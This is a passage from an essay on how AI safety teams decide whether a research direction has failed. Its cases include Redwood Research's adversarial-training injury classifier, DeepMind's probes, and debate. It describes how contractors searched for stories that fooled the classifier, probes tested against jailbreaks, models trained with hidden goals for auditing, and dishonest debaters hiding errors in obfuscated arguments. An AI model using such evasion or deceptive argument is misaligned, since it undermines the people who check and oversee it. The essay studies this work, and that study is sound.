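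The team still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model. It has found that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This conclusion is more useful than "the method failed" because other teams can tell which projects it should affect.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability this way. It argues that methods aimed at understanding require extra resources and are then compared with methods that ignore the inside of the model, so the work that survives is whatever performs best, even if it explains nothing. This is a reasonable worry, because a team could keep choosing the better probe and never learn why a model behaves as it does. But a test can measure understanding directly. In one experiment that the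 DeepMind team recommends as an example to follow, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. A team could use such tests and still compare its methods with simple ones.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In August 2021, Redwood Research began a project to build a language model that would continue stories without ever describing an injury. The researchers trained a classifier to reject injurious text and then used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a system and the developers train it on the mistakes. They hoped this could make a system extremely reliable, which would matter if a single failure of a future AI system could be catastrophic.

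The team had written down two goals: nobody should be able to find a story opening that gave a noticeable chance of an injurious continuation, and readers should like the filtered text about as much as the original. But the team hadn't decided how rare a failure had to be, and it doesn't seem to have set a date for stopping.

The published paper, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, reported that adversarial training had made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using Redwood's software needed 26 minutes to find a mistake, up from 13. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a much less favourable assessment about four months after the organisation first announced its results. The classifier still made mistakes on randomly chosen text at the same rate as before. It also missed some extreme cases. In one example, which took a researcher about 40 minutes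 to construct, a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave the text a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, contractors would need longer to fool it even though it was no safer on other text. Redwood had also asked the contractors to make the classifier as confident as possible that a text was harmless when it still described an injury, so they mostly wrote ambiguous descriptions. As a result, the classifier was trained on few examples of the worst failures, the ones the project was meant to prevent.

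Redwood proposed three changes:

- Reward contractors for finding the most serious mistakes.
- Retrain the classifier many times during the search. The team had done this only once with its final tools, so contractors could keep repeating the same trick.
- Choose a task in which a system can cause harm only if it is capable. The small classifier often failed simply because it didn't understand the text, and a larger model might have fixed that without teaching anyone much about alignment.

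In the terms of the previous section, Redwood blamed poor execution and a test that measured the wrong thing, and did not conclude that its central belief was false. The classifier had failed to learn even from the contractors' examples, and Redwood thought poor training choices could explain the results, so it didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work.

This explanation is plausible, but it's also the one most favorable to a direction the team still liked. Without agreed conditions for a fair attempt, nobody could tell whether the belief was false. Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check, which would give faster feedback.

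Redwood admitted that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive, said it regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a note to the announcement. For example, Redwood had reported that its software let contractors find mistakes about 1,000 times more cheaply than checking random text. A reader pointed out that contractors without the software would also do far better than random checking. Redwood agreed, and when it compared contractors with and without the software, those with it were about twice as fast. A team without outside readers might never have heard this objection, though any colleague could have made it.

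Outsiders mostly accepted Redwood's account. One critic thought the problem was well chosen but that Redwood could have realised much sooner that its approaches were unlikely to work. The critic guessed that a typical machine learning researcher would have called the project infeasible from the start, but wouldn't have treated that as a reason to avoid it. An outside forecast would still have been useful, because if most outsiders had given the project a 5% chance of success, Redwood could have planned an early test and a way to stop before doing much more work.

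By 2023 Redwood had largely left adversarial training. It later became known for work on AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. The 2022 account explains why one project fell short, but it doesn't cover why Redwood left the direction. In January 2026 Shlegeris and Greenblatt released *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation of nearly four hours, partly to put the organisation's past on public record, so some of that history may now be easier to find.

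Redwood's classifier looked good until people spent time attacking it, and the same could be true of DeepMind's linear probe. The probe scored 0.999 on two jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, but nobody had designed those jailbreaks to fool it. The result shows that autoencoders were the worse choice for this task, which was enough for the DeepMind team's decision, but it doesn't show that a linear probe would withstand a determined attacker.

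### Theoretical agendas and running records

When research is mostly theoretical, a team may have no simple baseline to compare its work with. Debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, is an early example. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges between them. The hope is that an honest debater will usually win because it can point out the other side's mistakes.

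Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the debate method with human debaters. They fixed several problems with the rules but reported in December 2020 that they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments, and the honest debater might know that the conclusion was wrong without being able to say which step had failed.

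The report described a serious obstacle, but research on debate continued. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules designed to avoid the problem, with mathematical guarantees under certain assumptions. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for the arguments that matter most. Still, a team that abandoned debate in 2020 would have drawn too broad a lesson from the failure of particular rules.

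The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has tried to develop mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, which it hopes to use to notice when a model gives an answer for an unusual reason. In 2025 David Matolcsi published a series of posts on obstacles in this agenda, including the difficulty of finding suitable explanations at all. The centre continued the work, but later that year it reported that it had organised its research around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs, so that, like DeepMind's team, it was trying to beat a simple method.

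Two researchers have kept public records of their work while it was still going on. One of them, the independent researcher John Wentworth, published his plan for solving alignment in 2021 and gave it a better than 50% chance of working in time. In his first update, at the end of 2022, he wrote that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years and that progress was roughly on schedule.

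Unlike the team accounts, these updates give readers a forecast to compare with later events. But Wentworth published the eight-year estimate only after the first year, so hindsight could have affected it. He also judged his progress largely by his own sense of how the work was going. The updates would be easier to check if each one also named a result he expected by the next.

Thomas Kwa began a public research journal in November 2023, partly because he thought junior safety researchers get poor feedback. A journal can preserve ideas that a researcher dropped within a week, which rarely appear in a retrospective. A journal is harder to score than a forecast log unless its entries contain probabilities and dates.

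### What the cases have in common

| Case | Forecast or criterion before the work | What changed minds | Time | Did others dispute the lesson? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | A predicted result, with no stopping criterion reported | A linear probe did better, and other tests were also negative | About 11 months after the team named them in its main goals | Yes, Marks thought the test said little about autoencoders |
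| Redwood's injury classifier | A goal, without a failure rate or a stopping date | Mistakes on random text and extreme examples | About 13 months from the start | Little, though one critic thought Redwood could have noticed sooner |
| Debate | None reported | Errors that honest debaters couldn't locate | About two and a half years after the proposal | Later researchers proposed new rules |
| Alignment Research Center's explanations | None reported | Theoretical obstacles; the centre chose a more concrete goal | Several years, and still active | The centre continued the agenda |
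| Wentworth's plan | A better than 50% chance of success | He has not dropped the plan | First update after one year | Not applicable |

None of the five accounts mentions a stopping criterion written in advance. Only Wentworth published a probability of success at the start. DeepMind's decision was the only one that relied on a comparison with a simple baseline, although the Alignment Research Center adopted such a comparison afterwards. The DeepMind case also gives the clearest lesson for other teams, probably because comparing the method with the baseline on the same tasks showed the team which tasks the method was bad at.

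Five cases are too few to show how common written criteria are. If 45% of safety teams used them, a random sample of five would include no such team about 5% of the time. Some of these teams may have had criteria that they didn't mention. The table also can't show whether criteria would have helped, because it contains no team that reported using them.

The sample is also far from random. Everyone in it was willing to publish, and most of them wrote for the same few online forums, where readers reward candour. A moderator featured the DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results, and readers praised Redwood for correcting its earlier claims. Both teams also had other research to move to. A team whose only direction had failed would have had more to lose by publishing, and might have disbanded before writing an account.

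Selective publication can also distort the apparent causes of failure. Suppose safety teams drop 30 directions, 10 because a technical belief proved false and 20 because of poor management or personal conflict. If teams publish 40% of the first kind and 5% of the second, readers will see four technical failures and one of the other kind, and would conclude that false beliefs cause 80% of failures rather than 33%. None of the accounts here cites a conflict between colleagues or a leader who ignored a warning as a cause, but that is very weak evidence about how often such things happen. The records of closed programmes are mostly unavailable, so these cases also can't show whether teams without outside feedback take longer to stop.
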